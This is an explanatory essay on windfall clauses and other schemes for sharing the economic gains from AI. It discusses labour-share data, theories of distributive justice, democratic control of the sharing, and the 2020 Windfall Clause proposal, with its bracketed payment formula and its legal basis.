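# Windfall clauses and the sharing of economic gains from AI under democratic control

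## Who gains from AI, and what public control of the sharing means

A windfall clause is an AI company's binding promise, made before it is rich, to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extreme. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea and took profits of about 1% of gross world product (the total value of everything the world economy produces in a year) as a rough mark of "extreme". Other proposals for sharing the economic gains from AI would have governments tax the gains and pay them out, or make the public part-owner of the companies. All of these proposals respond to the worry that AI could earn a great deal for its owners while doing little for people who live on wages, or leaving them worse off.

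Nobody knows whether this will happen. It depends on how readily firms replace people with AI, how many companies end up selling it, and who holds the shares.

### From wages to profits

Economists split a country's income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that the US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0% of business output outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the preceding year real hourly pay rose by 1.0% and output per hour by 2.1%, which roughly explains how workers can earn more and still receive a smaller share.

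Whether cheaper AI lowers labour's share of income depends on how far firms substitute it for workers. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the labour share falls when firms respond by raising their use of AI relative to labour by more than 1%, because their spending shifts towards AI, and rises when they raise it by less. Economists call this percentage response the elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that, in its model, an expansion of AI lowers the labour share if and only if the elasticity is above one. With the paper's baseline numbers, 10% more AI capital raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so the labour share falls from 53% of income to roughly 52.5%. These are results from a calibrated model, not observations, but they show that AI can raise wages and still shift income to owners.

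Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, extend the same logic to full automation. In their model, production needs both physical equipment and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks require a human, human labour stays scarce, and AI's share of income and the inequality it adds rise for a while and then fall back. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Almost all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, above all computers and robots, because software spreads at once to every available machine and only the machines remain scarce.

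If that is right, the owners of data centres may gain the most in the long run, and a scheme that collects only from AI developers would miss them. However, the model leaves market power unspecified, and a developer without serious rivals could presumably keep more of the gains.

AI probably explains little of the low labour share of 2026. The data firm Haver Analytics, using a measure that strips out some taxes, finds a fall from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It says the further fall that many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. People disagree about what caused the decline. The news site GDN Online pointed to weaker unions and to factories moving abroad, while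 Haver Analytics finds it plausible that the cause was an early form of capital able to act on its own, which arrived with the dot-com era. If Haver Analytics is right, AI would extend a trend that is already twenty years old, but if unions and offshoring were the cause, the past decline is little evidence about AI either way.

There is also a respectable case that AI will narrow some gaps between workers. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), he described an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. AI cut their average time by 40% and improved quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst unaided improved most. Barr saw little evidence so far of economy-wide job losses, but some evidence that young people in certain occupations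 find it harder to get a first job. The experiment doesn't show how workers and owners will split the extra output. An employer whose weakest staff can now do the work of the strongest may not need to pay anyone more.

### Few sellers, few shareholders

If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards cost, and much of the gain would go to customers. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to expect only a few companies instead. A model costs a lot to build but little to run for each extra customer, which favours companies that are already large. If systems can apply what they learn in one field to another, a company also gains by working in many fields at once. Barr adds that the leading companies can use AI to develop better AI, which may extend their lead.

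O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is settled. If skills transfer badly between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one global giant. If developers learn to train good models on less data, large companies would lose part of their advantage. Barr also takes seriously the possibility that AI will instead become a cheap commodity that any small business can buy.

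A company without close competitors can earn what economists call rent, meaning income above what was needed to get the work or investment done. Suppose investors would have paid for a data centre in return for $10 million a year, but it earns $50 million because nobody else can offer the same service. The extra $40 million is rent. Rent appeals to tax designers because, in principle, a government can take it without stopping the investment. In practice, it is hard to identify. Investors who back ten risky ventures and lose their money on nine need a very large profit on the tenth, so part of what later looks like rent was the reason they invested.

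Who gains also depends on who owns the companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, down from 21.2% in 2002. The poorer half of households held 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

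In a hypothetical economy of ten people, total income is 100 and the labour share is 60%. Everyone earns the same wage of 6. One person owns 90% of the capital and the other nine split the rest equally, so the large owner receives 42 in total from wages and capital, and each of the others receives about 6.4. After AI is adopted, the labour share falls to 40%.

| | Total income | Labour share | The large owner | Each of the other nine |
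|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 42 | 6.4 |
| After AI, income doubles | 200 | 40% | 116 | 9.3 |
| After AI, income grows by a fifth | 120 | 40% | 69.6 | 5.6 |

In both versions of the future, the large owner goes from earning about six and a half times as much as each of the others to more than twelve times as much. Whether the other nine end up richer or poorer than before depends on how much the economy grows. If all ten had owned equal amounts of capital, each would receive 20 in the doubled economy whatever the labour share was. A rising capital share is harmful because ownership is unequal, which is why some proposals try to change who owns the assets and others try to redistribute the income afterwards.

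### The main instruments

The proposals use five basic devices, often in combination:

- A corporate promise: a company binds itself in advance to give away part of its profits if they become very large.
- Tax and transfer: the state taxes profits, capital or the use of AI, and pays the money out or spends it on services.
- A public wealth fund: the state holds investments on the public's behalf, and may pay everyone a regular dividend from them.
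- Personal capital: each person receives income-earning assets of their own, such as shares in AI companies.
- A global dividend: people everywhere receive a payment, including those in countries with no AI companies to tax.

The last of these addresses a problem that the American figures don't show. When a country's people own none of the leading AI companies, the profits go abroad, and its government may have little to redistribute.

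### Sharing the money and sharing the decisions

People in the AI industry often describe such plans as "democratising" AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identify four meanings of the word. It can mean letting more people use AI or letting more people help to build it. It can also mean democratising profits, which is spreading widely and fairly the value that AI companies accumulate, or democratising governance, which is giving a wider community, including the people AI affects, influence over how companies develop, use and share it.

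The profits from AI can be democratised without democratising its governance, and the reverse is also possible. If a company mailed half its profits to the world's population in equal cheques, it would have democratised its profits, but its board would still choose the fraction and which systems to release next year, and no recipient would have a vote on either. A country could also have strict laws on AI, passed by an elected parliament after long public debate, while all the profit still went to a few thousand shareholders. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called for "real democratisation" of AI on the ground that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Seger and colleagues read him as talking about money.

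They give governance priority. In their view, how good a decision to spread profits or open up access to a model is depends on how well it fits the interests and values of the people who will live with it, and democratic procedures are the way to find that out. Those procedures are supposed to produce legitimacy, a general acceptance that the decision was made fairly, even if people don't agree on it.

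Under some theories of justice, a person who loses their job to AI is owed an income, and it seems odd that a majority could cancel that debt by voting against paying it. At most, this is a reason to let some claims limit what voters may decide. Somebody still has to settle the rate, the recipients and much else, and the objection is no reason to return those decisions to the company's board.

One form of democratic control over the gains from AI is control over how much a sharing scheme collects. Voters have this control when their representatives set the tax rate or the size of the public's stake and can change it later, but not when a company writes the formula into its own promise.

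Public control can also mean deciding who receives the money, which depends partly on what the money is for. Seger and colleagues list several reasons for sharing AI profits, and these favour different people. Easing the harm from automation suggests paying workers who lose their jobs. If the aim is to narrow the gap between countries, the money might go to people in the ones that have fallen behind. Generative AI also draws its value from training data that embodies centuries of human effort, which might be a reason to pay writers and artists, or possibly everyone. Different bodies can control the amount and the recipients. A parliament could set a tax and let an independent foundation choose the beneficiaries, and under the Windfall Clause of O'Keefe and colleagues, the money would go to a separate "Distributor" to pass on.

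In its most demanding sense, public control means control over what the companies do, including which systems they release, how quickly they automate other people's work, and what risks they take with everyone's safety. None of the five instruments provides this by itself. Even a public wealth fund that holds many AI shares gives the public a say only if the shares carry votes and someone answerable to the public casts them. Conversely, a government can require safety tests without collecting any money from the companies.

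Sharing the money could make the companies harder to control. If every household received a dividend that rose with AI profits, every household would have a financial reason to oppose a safety rule that would lower them. Voters might still support the rule, but having a stake in the industry would not necessarily make them keener to restrain it.

Any sharing scheme should be judged partly by which injustices it can repair. Payments can replace lost wages, but it is much less clear that they can make up for having no say over a technology that rearranges one's life. Payments to Americans also do nothing for people in other countries who lost their work to an American product.

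If a legislature can abolish an AI dividend with an ordinary vote, any new budget could end it. Supporters therefore have reason to entrench the dividend, making it harder to change than an ordinary law, by writing it into a constitution, a contract or private property rights. They have even more reason if they fear that AI companies will become too powerful for anyone to hold them to a promise. But whatever stops a future government from raiding the fund may also stop future voters from raising the rate, adding people the founders left out, or spending the money on something they need more.

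## Standards of justice for judging how the gains are shared

Whether later voters would wrong anyone by cutting an AI dividend depends on whether anyone had a right to it. Philosophers disagree about what people owe one another, but a government can't stay neutral by waiting for them to agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* points out, laws on tax, property and companies already shape who gets what. A government that keeps those laws unchanged is therefore choosing the present distribution over every available alternative.

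### One economy, three ways of sharing it

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, whose members earn $20,000, $50,000 and $100,000 a year before AI. AI then multiplies the top group's investment income and lowers the bottom group's pay.

Under Option 1, the government does nothing. Under Option 2, it pays everybody a dividend of 25, funded by taxing each member of the middle group 10 and each member of the top group 65. The tax discourages some investment, so the top group earns 350 before tax instead of 400. Under Option 3, the government redistributes so much that the economy produces only a little over half of what it would under Option 1.

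| | Bottom group | Middle group | Top group | Total income | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 50 | 100 | 170 | 11.51 |
| Option 1: no sharing | 15 | 50 | 400 | 465 | 12.61 |
| Option 2: a dividend | 40 | 65 | 310 | 415 | 13.60 |
| Option 3: heavy sharing | 70 | 75 | 120 | 265 | 13.35 |

Option 1 produces the most income, 465 in total (15 + 50 + 400). Utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by the total welfare it produces, needn't choose it, because an extra thousand dollars does more for someone on 15 than for someone on 400. A common way to allow for this is to measure welfare by the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, whether from 20 to 40 or from 200 to 400. Option 2 is best by this measure, with a total of 3.69 + 4.17 + 5.74 = 13.60, compared with 2.71 + 3.91 + 5.99 = 12.61 for Option 1 and 4.25 + 4.32 +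 4.79 = 13.35 for Option 3 (allowing for rounding).

This standard counts everybody's welfare equally and supports redistribution because money does more good for people who have less. Which option ranks highest depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If welfare is minus one divided by income, which makes that value fall faster, Option 3 beats Option 2, with a welfare score of −0.036 compared with −0.044. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarians who share the same principle recommend everything from laissez-faire capitalism to strongly egalitarian states because they make different assumptions of this kind.

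John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most of the later debate, had a deeper objection. A person may sensibly put up with a hard year for the sake of a better life, because they get the benefit themselves. But when a society makes some people suffer so that others gain more, the people who suffer don't get the benefit. This objection matters more as the profits from AI grow, because a large enough gain at the top can outweigh a loss at the bottom. In the example, raising the top group's income under Option 1 from 400 to 1,100 would give Option 1 the highest sum of logarithms, even though the bottom group would be poorer than before AI.

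### Making the worst-off as well off as possible

Rawls's own rule for incomes is the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it, so a government may not trade them away to raise incomes at the bottom. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what their place in it would be. He thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it. In the example, that means Option 3, which gives the bottom group 70.

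Under the option the principle requires, each member of the top group gets 190 less than under Option 2, while each member of the bottom group gets 30 more and each member of the middle group 10 more. The principle would require the same choice even if the bottom group gained only 1. People who didn't know their place in society might reasonably accept a slightly lower minimum in return for a much better chance of doing well.

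G. A. Cohen, by contrast, thought the principle allowed too much inequality. Heavy sharing reduces output because talented people work less when they can keep less, and Cohen asked why they would do that if they sincerely accepted the difference principle. He thought extra pay was fair for dangerous or unpleasant work, but not as a bribe to do work that is already more fulfilling than most. If AI takes over most work, the need to motivate workers will justify less inequality than it does now, though investors may still need a return. Rawls's principle could then require nearly equal incomes.

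Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the law of property and the organisation of the economy. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI is now part of that structure, because algorithms help decide who gets parole, a loan or public housing. He draws a minimum and a full standard from the difference principle. The minimum is that a technology must not leave the worst-off worse off than before, whatever else it achieves, so Option 1 fails. The full standard is that AI systems must make the worst-off as well off as they can, compared with alternative designs. The minimum is much easier to apply. It is hard to see how anyone could check the full standard, since that means knowing what would have happened with systems that nobody built.

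Gabriel also denies that private innovation followed by redistribution is enough. Some chances to prevent inequality exist only while people are designing and introducing a system. A later payment may also not repair damage to people's self-respect, and Rawls counted the social conditions for self-respect among the goods a just society must distribute.

### Enough for everyone

Someone who is unmoved by the gap between 120 and 400 may still think that nobody should have to live on 15. On the sufficiency view, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did much to popularise, justice requires that everyone have enough, and inequality above that line does not matter in itself. The view is appealing because poverty seems bad when people go without things they need, and that would be just as bad if nobody else were rich.

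If 35 is enough, Options 2 and 3 pass and Option 1 fails. The standard gives no reason to prefer Option 2 or Option 3, although they differ by 150 in total income and by 30 at the bottom. The result also depends heavily on the level of the floor, since a floor of 45 would rule out Option 2 as well. If AI made a country ten times richer, a floor based on today's cost of living would let the owners keep almost all of the increase.

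A weaker test is that AI should leave nobody worse off than before. Only Option 1 fails it, because the bottom group drops from 20 to 15. Most people would probably accept this test as a minimum, but it treats incomes before AI as a fair starting point, and an outcome of 20, 50 and 1,000 would pass.

### Luck and desert

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are just only when they result from people's choices, or from other things for which people are responsible. Two school-leavers might work equally hard, one to become a translator and the other an electrician. If AI then ruins the first career but not the second, neither of them chose the difference, so on this view the electrician has no right to be so much better off.

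Ronald Dworkin, an early contributor to this school, proposed a way to work out what the lucky owe the unlucky. He asked how much insurance against having few marketable talents people would buy if they all had the same money and none of them knew what their talents were. One could likewise ask how much insurance against automation people with equal money would have bought before anyone knew whose skills AI would replace. The answer would be speculative, but it would give a reason for setting compensation at one level rather than another.

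Luck and choice are hard to separate in practice. The translator could have retrained, but how easy that was would depend partly on her talents and upbringing, which she did not choose. The example can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show why people are in the bottom group.

Desert theorists think people should receive what they have earned through productive work. They disagree about whether what someone has earned depends on the value of their contribution, the effort they made or the costs they bore. An engineer who spent years making a model work has a claim on any of these grounds, and we would miss that claim if we judged only the final incomes. Critics usually object that how much someone can contribute depends heavily on things outside their control.

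AI makes desert harder to apply. A shareholder who risked her savings on an early AI company bore a cost, but it isn't clear what someone who inherited the same shares has done to deserve the return. A high return may still help attract the next investor, but that makes it an incentive rather than a reward for past work. Desert theories also usually cover only working adults and leave basic needs to some other principle, so they would provide little guidance if many people could not find work.

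### Nozick's case against forced sharing

Robert Nozick, the best-known modern libertarian philosopher, thought that tables of incomes leave out the most important facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with three people who receive 4, 22 and 13 under one distribution and 20, 8 and 8 under another. The first distribution has the larger total, but suppose it arises because the first person is the second's slave and the third is the overseer, while under the other distribution the slave has gone free. Nobody could sensibly choose between the distributions without knowing about the slavery.

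Under Nozick's entitlement theory, people have a right to whatever they justly acquired when nobody owned it, or justly received from someone who had a right to it. A distribution is just if everyone has a right to what they hold. Nozick asked readers to start with whatever distribution they thought was fair, then imagine a million fans each paying 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. He argued that if the starting point was just and everyone paid willingly, the result is just too. An AI company with a hundred million willing subscribers could make the same argument. If the argument works, a tax that funds a dividend is wrong no matter how poor the worst-off group is.

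Rawls replied that people earn their money under rules they know in advance, including the tax rules. On his view, Chamberlain never had a right to the whole $250,000, only to what he could keep under a fair system of taxes. Nozick would say this assumes the tax was fair, which is what they were arguing about.

Nozick's theory supports AI companies less than it appears to, because he accepted that nobody can acquire permanent property in an unowned thing if this worsens the position of others who can no longer use it. The bottom group is worse off under Option 1, but a libertarian could answer that its members lost customers to a competitor, not access to something unowned.

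A more serious difficulty is that much existing property was at some point taken by theft or force, and Nozick never worked out how to correct this. He admitted that, without such an account, nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfers unless correcting past injustice clearly could not justify it. This condition is hard to meet while people still dispute whether AI companies had a right to their training data. A windfall clause avoids the dispute because the company chooses to give away its profits.

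### A share in what nobody alive made

A different argument for sharing is that the owners of AI are profiting from something that belongs partly to everyone. Thomas Paine made the classic version of this argument, about land, in *Agrarian Justice* (written in 1795–96). Nobody made the earth, he reasoned, so in its natural state it was the common property of the human race. Farmers had a right to the value they added by cultivating it. But nobody could separate that value from the soil, so landowners had taken everyone else's share of the soil too, and owed the community a ground-rent for it.

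Paine estimated that about £43 million of property passed to heirs in England each year. He proposed taking a tenth of it, and roughly another tenth when the heirs were not direct descendants. The money would fund payments to everyone, rich or poor, of £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. He called the payment "a right, and not a charity". He also held that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began, which is an early version of the test that Option 1 fails.

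AI developers also rely on training data they did not make, which, as Seger and colleagues noted, embodies centuries of human effort. Paine's argument doesn't carry over easily from land to knowledge, because he thought that things people make belong to whoever made them, and people made the books. One could reply that most of the writers are dead and that today's developers inherited the result for free. But everyone else inherited it too, and training a model on a book doesn't stop others from reading it, whereas fencing a field keeps other people out.

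Even if the public owns part of the value of AI, nobody knows how large that part is. Paine's figure of a tenth was more or less a guess. His argument was about land, so it applies better to the land under a data centre than to the model running inside.

Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, has taken this line of thought furthest. He believes people should have "real freedom", meaning the means to do what they might want to do as well as the right to do it. He would share the value of unequally held external resources through the highest basic income a society can sustain. He counts jobs among these resources. He argues that a good job is a valuable asset when such jobs are scarce, so part of the salary resembles a gift, and the state may tax that part for everyone's benefit. If AI made good jobs scarcer, there would be more of this value to share. *Real Freedom for All Revisited*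 (2017) keeps Van Parijs's goal of the highest sustainable basic income but rejects his argument from external resources, including the part about jobs. The case for a basic income can therefore be made without claiming that everyone already owns the money.

### Power and status

Some egalitarians, including Elizabeth Anderson and Jonathan Wolff, think these standards focus too much on who has what. They argue that the main point of equality is for people to live together as equals, with none dominating or looking down on others, a view often called relational equality. Its supporters worry that a state may insult people by compensating them for being untalented or unlucky. They still care about money, but largely because large differences in wealth affect people's standing and power.

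Rawls shared part of this concern. Martin O'Neill explains in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* that Rawls came to reject the capitalist welfare state, which many readers had assumed he was defending. Rawls thought even generous benefits would leave a small group in control of the economy and much of politics. He preferred what he called a property-owning democracy, which in O'Neill's account spreads ownership of productive capital widely, taxes inheritance and large gifts heavily, and limits the influence of private money on politics. Changing who owns assets, instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards, is now often called predistribution.

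O'Neill imagines a society in which a small elite makes all the decisions about investment and production. The state could tax the elite until everyone had the same income, but the elite would still decide what jobs existed and how the economy developed. Transfers might even make things worse if recipients came to see themselves as passive beneficiaries. O'Neill finds this argument for property-owning democracy stronger than Rawls's argument from equality of opportunity, since heavy inheritance taxes and excellent public schools might secure equal opportunity without spreading capital so widely.

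The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose that the income of 310 in Option 2 comes from shares that let the top group decide which jobs to automate. A relational egalitarian might then prefer a fourth arrangement with the same incomes and more widely held shares. The view's weakness is that it gives little guidance on amounts, such as whether the bottom group should have 40 or 70, provided that neither figure leaves its members at anyone else's mercy. Spreading shares may also do little to spread power, because a hundred million small shareholders will find it hard to act together against the managers.

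### Which complaints can money answer?

People who object to the profits from AI often have more specific grievances than these theories describe. They may say that companies used people's work without paying, that AI destroyed livelihoods, that too few people receive the gains, that the owners now dominate everyone else, or that nobody asked the public. A dividend might address some of these complaints but not others.

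The complaint about unpaid work belongs to what Aristotle called corrective justice. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) explains, corrective justice undoes wrongful gains and losses, while distributive justice concerns how a society shares out wealth, honours and opportunities. Payment can in principle settle the complaint of creators who would have licensed their work at some price, but it can't fully settle the complaint of those who would have refused at any price. Lawyers distinguish between claims protected by a liability rule, which lets others take something if they pay compensation, and claims protected by a property rule, which requires consent first. If a property rule protects authors' claims, paying them later doesn't cancel the wrong.

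The money would also have to reach the people who are owed it. A US Senate bill for a public AI fund finds that AI was built on stolen work, but an equal dividend would pay a novelist the same as someone who had never published anything.

Whether money can make up for a lost livelihood depends on what people got from their work. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Caleb Althorpe and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns list five benefits that philosophers commonly find in work: income, the development of one's abilities, community, meaning, and contributing to society. They argue that if machines did most paid and unpaid work and everyone had a guaranteed income, people could find the first four elsewhere. Even if robots took over professional sport, for example, people could still train and become excellent athletes.

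Social contribution is different, because Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs. Someone who builds a house for fun, when robots could easily have built it, has not met a need in the same way. Yet they doubt that losing the chance to contribute would matter much. Contributing matters to people's self-respect now because everyone depends on everyone else's work, and it might stop mattering if people no longer depended on each other in this way.

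That may be right about the distant future, but it offers little comfort to someone who loses her job while most of her neighbours keep theirs. She would have an income and plenty of free time in a society that still respects people for working. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns set the near term aside, so their argument does not show that cash would be enough for her. Alan Thomas, a philosopher at the University of York, argues that the state should act as employer of last resort instead of paying a basic income. A job from the state would address her complaint more directly, provided the work was useful. Money can replace the lost wage and, given time, may help people find most of the other benefits of work, but it probably can't replace the sense of being needed while others still feel needed.

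A guaranteed income would not share out the remaining work either. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect humans to keep doing the emotional side of caring for children and old people, because it requires empathy, which they think machines cannot feel. They cite research in which stay-at-home fathers did 19 hours of childcare a week and their employed partners did 21. If that pattern continued, men would get most of the new leisure and women most of the remaining work. To remedy this, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest compulsory care service for everyone.

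Unequal shares are the easiest complaint to address with money, because the complaint is about money. A large enough transfer could in principle equalize the shares, but the state would have to repeat it every year if ownership stayed concentrated. The right size for the transfer depends on which standard of justice one accepts and on whether people in other countries also have a claim.

Cash does much less about domination by owners. A guaranteed income can help a little by making it easier for a worker to leave a bad employer, but it gives nobody a vote on what an AI company does. A government also cannot distribute respect the way it distributes money. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes the view, associated with the philosopher Iris Marion Young, that respect and esteem exist in how people treat one another and are not goods to divide into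 shares. Ownership with real voting power could answer part of this complaint, as could laws that limit what the owners may do.

The complaint that nobody asked the public is about consent. Gabriel, drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, argues that when a technology affects people's lives deeply enough, they have a right to be consulted and to have a chance to influence the decision. Gabriel also argues that requiring a public justification for the most powerful private projects may protect freedom overall, even if it leaves less room for private experiments, because unregulated projects can also interfere with people's freedom.

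*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, the last being what people would agree to under suitable conditions. A dividend might strengthen the case for hypothetical consent, because people who did not know their place in society would be more likely to accept AI if it came with a guaranteed income. It does not establish explicit consent, because someone who cashes a cheque after a company has already transformed her industry has not agreed to the transformation, and refusing the cheque would not have stopped it. A dividend could help secure explicit consent if voters were offered it beforehand and were free to turn it down.

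## The Windfall Clause proposed in 2020

A windfall clause is voluntary, so a company can adopt one without a majority in any parliament. But the company must be willing to sign, and there must be some way to enforce its commitment once it has become enormously rich.

According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom also set out a "common good principle" there, which Cullen O'Keefe summed up in a 2019 talk as the premise that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. After Bostrom's proposal, O'Keefe led a team at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford that worked out a scheme with numbers, a legal defence and a long list of objections. O'Keefe and colleagues disclose that OpenAI helped to fund the work and employed O'Keefe by the time it came out. They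 offered the clause as a starting point, and wrote that they were not very confident companies should adopt it.

### What a company would owe

The clause is a contract between an AI company (the signatory) and the distributor that receives the money. Because the distributor is a party to the contract, it could sue a company that didn't pay.

A formula called the windfall function sets the amount. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six aims:

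- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether the company has paid what it owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy, so ordinary growth doesn't turn ordinary profits into a windfall.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause, such as lost jobs and inequality.
- Pre-windfall commitment: the company starts paying small sums before its profits become extreme, which gives everyone practice and is evidence that it meant the promise to bind.
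- Incentive alignment: earning more always leaves the company with more.
- Competitiveness: signing doesn't put the company far behind rivals that haven't signed.

The proposal's illustrative formula works like income tax brackets, with pre-tax profit measured as a percentage of gross world product (GWP). Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The last column below shows what a company at the top of each bracket would owe as a share of its total profit.

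| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% of profits |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of profits |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% of profits |
| Above 10% | 50% | 46.8% of profits |

A company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profits.

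O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. This is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. Divided equally among ten billion people, though, it would be about $49 each, so whether it is adequate depends a lot on how many people share it.

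The most profitable company in 2018 was the state oil company Saudi Aramco, which earned about $111 billion in a world economy of $85.8 trillion. Its profits were 0.129% of GWP, just inside the 1% bracket, and it would have owed that rate on the $25.2 billion above the threshold, or roughly $252 million. (The $111 billion appears to be profit after tax, so the actual amount would have been higher.) Apple came second with profits of about 0.06% of GWP and would have owed nothing. Even in a world economy of $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion before tax would owe only $800 million, or 0.4% of its profits.

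The low rates are deliberate. A typical company among the 500 largest in the United States already gives away about 1% of its pre-tax profits, and the 20% rate is close to the 21% federal tax on corporate profits. But the brackets apply to each company separately, so a handful of companies sharing the market could owe much less than one company with the same combined profits, even though the public might need the money just as much. Five companies that each earned 0.9% of GWP would together owe 0.04% of GWP, while a single company earning the same total would owe 0.709%, nearly eighteen times as much.

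### Why directors could sign, and why they might want to

Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so shareholders might well ask a court to stop them from promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated.

Delaware allows companies to give to charity. Under the business judgment rule, its judges don't second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal interest, even if the benefit to the company is intangible. They also ask whether a gift was reasonable, using the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues give that limit as 10% of taxable income. In the leading case, shareholders objected when a company paid for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. The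 two sides disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's income or more than 15%, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, and the companies won all of them. At least two of the modern cases were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the same ruling, so the record is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

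A payment under the clause could easily exceed 10% of income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should instead judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it with the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

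To estimate the expected cost, *The Windfall Clause* assumes that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. It discounts future payments by 10% a year, because investors value money less the later it arrives. The expected cost of the whole promise is then $649 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million that year, measured in the same dollars.

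The result depends heavily on the odds and the date. If the company has a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the same method gives an expected cost of about $170 billion. No court has approved a gift anywhere near that size. The legal argument is therefore strongest for companies that will probably never have to pay, and it weakens as a company's prospects improve. O'Keefe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about willingness to sign. They regard the project as urgent because the clause will cost a company more the closer it gets to a windfall.

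O'Keefe and colleagues think a promise that directors make early enough would hold. If the distributor does something in return, such as publicising the gifts, the clause is an ordinary contract. If it does nothing, American courts often enforce a pledge to charity anyway, because other people rely on it. Shareholders would normally have three years from the date of signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period, so by the time a windfall arrived it would probably be too late to object. They warn, however, that judges may be more willing than usual to depart from precedent when a contract is this unusual.

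The company also benefits from its promise. Signing may please customers and help the company hire AI researchers, some of whom have protested against their employers' military contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A promise that will probably never cost anything seems unlikely to have such a large effect. The more persuasive reason to sign is political. A company that makes trillions while many people lose their jobs can expect governments to tax it heavily or seize its assets, and a promise to share might make them less inclined to do so. These benefits would begin when the company signed, decades before it might have to pay.

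The clause has an odd precedent from 1946, when a Belgian mining company offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The company had made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits had become a political embarrassment. The governor refused the cheque because he didn't want to draw attention to how large the profits were.

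### Ways out of the promise

With trillions of dollars at stake, a signatory would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes, such as assigning its profits to a subsidiary or sister company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group together, wherever it earned them, so moving money within the group wouldn't reduce what the signatory owed.

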